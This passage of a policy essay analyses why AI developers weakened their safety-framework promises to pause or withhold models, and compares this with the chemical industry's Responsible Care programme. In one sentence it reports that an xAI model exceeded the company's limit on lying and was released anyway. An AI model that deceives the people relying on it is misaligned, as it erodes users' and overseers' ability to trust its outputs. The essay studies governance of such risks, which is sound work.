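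The result also depends on the payoffs. If customers or courts punished a company that went ahead alone, cutting its payoff from 8 to 5, neither company would want to break a joint pause. A fine of slightly more than 2 for going ahead would have the same effect. But the fine would have to exceed 3 before Alder would pause without knowing what Birch would do. A law with modest penalties could therefore keep developers from breaking an agreement to pause, even if the penalties were too small to make any of them pause alone.

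Some companies may have different payoffs. If Birch thinks the danger is exaggerated, a joint pause might be worth only 2 to it, which is less than the 3 it gets from racing. No conditional promise would then persuade Birch to pause, however good the monitoring, because Birch prefers the race that Alder threatens to resume. This is the best argument for Anthropic's position and also a good argument for regulation.

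### Why did the wording change?

Five explanations seem plausible, and each should have left different traces in the revisions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Competition | Companies weaken the promises that could cost them ground to rivals, and keep or add others |
| Rising cost near a threshold | A company loosens a rule shortly before the rule would restrict it |
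| Ambiguous evaluations | Judgement replaces numbers and fixed tests, but crossing a threshold has the same consequences as before |
| Political climate | Promises weaken when governments lose interest in AI safety, and become firmer when they regain it |
| Learning from practice | Changes follow experience, and go in both directions |

**Competition** is the explanation that best fits the content of the revisions. The promises that weakened were mostly promises to stop, to withhold a release or to pay for very strong security, all of which can let a rival get ahead. Publishing reports helps rivals much less, and companies now promise more of them. The timing also fits, since three developers added or broadened clauses about rivals within about six months. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as a reason, telling Time that the company couldn't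 make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Competition explains the timing less well, because it was already intense in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their strongest promises. It also explains the wording of the companies' commitments better than it explains their conduct. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although no rule clearly required either decision. Companies under competitive pressure apparently still hold models back sometimes, but don't want to commit to doing so in advance.

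The growing difficulty of meeting the commitments explains some of that timing, at least at Anthropic. The company narrowed its security standard for insiders in the same month that it activated ASL-3. It removed its lower threshold for AI research two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic's leaders also thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within about two years. Keeping the old policy would then have required slowing down drastically, because the company had no other realistic way to protect its weights against states in that time.

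Gallagher quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic gave in to it, but any burdensome if-then commitment creates the same pressure.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in July 2024. They wrote, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that frontier developers need enormous amounts of money and computing power from people who won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company that began with good intentions would have to act like any other.

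Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment, so the prediction was right about the most important promise in the best-known policy. It was otherwise wrong, or at least too strong, because Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and added new duties. "Easily" doesn't fit well either, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. There is little public evidence that investors demanded it, so Hermle and Leicht may have predicted the outcome correctly but for the wrong reason.

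OpenAI is the main exception to the pattern of developers loosening a rule just before it would constrain them. It rated Astra Critical without first raising the threshold. But this was easier because in April 2025 OpenAI had adopted a standard that it had discretion to interpret, so reaching Critical delayed it by only a few weeks.

When a model exceeded xAI's limit on lying, the company released the model and left the rule unchanged. A promise that is hard to keep can therefore fail without any change in its wording, and a study of revisions alone would miss such cases.

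Ambiguous evaluations are a good explanation for why Google and xAI removed numbers from their frameworks. If a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, a precise pass mark gives a false impression of safety, so a company might in good faith prefer a broader judgement.

But ambiguity doesn't justify changing what a company does after it has decided that a model is dangerous. Meta's old promise to stop applied only to models it had already rated critical, so better tests would not have affected the promise. Companies also don't have to resolve uncertainty in favour of release, as Anthropic showed when it switched to ASL-3.

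Companies could also do more to reduce the uncertainty. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous or related task with and without the model's help. These trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic's large one gave unclear results, so it would be unfair to blame the whole gap on a lack of effort. But a company that cites ambiguity as a reason for softer rules should try hard to resolve it.

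**The political climate** can explain only some of the loosening. It became much less favourable to AI safety in early 2025, when a new US administration took office and the Paris summit emphasised the benefits of AI. Google and OpenAI both loosened their frameworks between February and April that year. But the first important loosening came before the US election, in October 2024, when Anthropic broadened its competitor clause. Anthropic's largest retreat, in February 2026, came after California's law on frameworks took effect.

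The political climate changed again during 2026. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. By December Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

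If politics drives the wording, companies should now be making firm promises again. So far the evidence is mixed. xAI adopted a rule close to the EU code's in June, six companies signed the White House accord in September, and Anthropic paused some releases in November. But none of the four companies that weakened their pause promises has restored the old wording. Frameworks take time to revise, so the versions published in 2027 will be a better test.

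Anthropic prefers to describe its own changes as **learning from practice**, which also explains many of the additions, such as OpenAI's closer monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found that safety goals motivate staff most when they are ambitious but achievable, and it based its Roadmap on this idea.

This explanation is much less convincing for the promises to pause. When Google made its hold optional in February 2025, no frontier developer had publicly used such a promise, so there was no experience to learn from. Karnofsky also began arguing for a new RSP that February, three months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. By then he had seen the policy at work inside the company, but not the ASL-3 activation, when it changed Anthropic's behaviour most.

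The lessons companies drew also tended to favour them. Anthropic, for example, responded to most of its 2024 lapses by relaxing or clarifying the rule. OpenAI drew stricter lessons from its accidents in 2026, but has apparently not yet written them into the Preparedness Framework. If experience were the main reason the wording changed, we would expect companies to have found more often that a promise to stop was too weak.

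Competition and rising cost together probably explain most of the retreat from promises to stop. Their effects are hard to separate because a pause is expensive mainly when rivals carry on. Ambiguity explains much of the loss of precision, and many of the new duties came from experience. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on a handful of companies that read and copy one another's frameworks. Legal liability is a possible sixth cause, but it came too late to explain most of the early loosening.

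### An older programme: Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary safety promises. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and dealing with neighbours. It made the programme a condition of membership in the late 1980s. For more than a decade the programme did not require outsiders to certify that members were following the codes.

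In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members with those of other chemical companies and found that the members were improving more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what members commit to do.

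Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013 using data from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants whose owners did not take part. But in a separate study, they found that the programme reduced accidents.

The two results may differ because companies keep the promises that also protect themselves. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. This suggests that AI developers are more likely to keep promises to guard model weights than promises to give up a profitable release for the public's benefit. Anthropic's weaker standard for insiders shows that a developer may weaken even a promise to guard weights.

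The comparison is limited because the researchers had yearly emissions figures for many plants, including many outside the programme. There are only a few frontier developers, nearly all of them have made promises, and nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. The chemical association began requiring its members to obtain independent certification more than ten years after the programme started. About three years after the first White House pledge, the companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire auditors.
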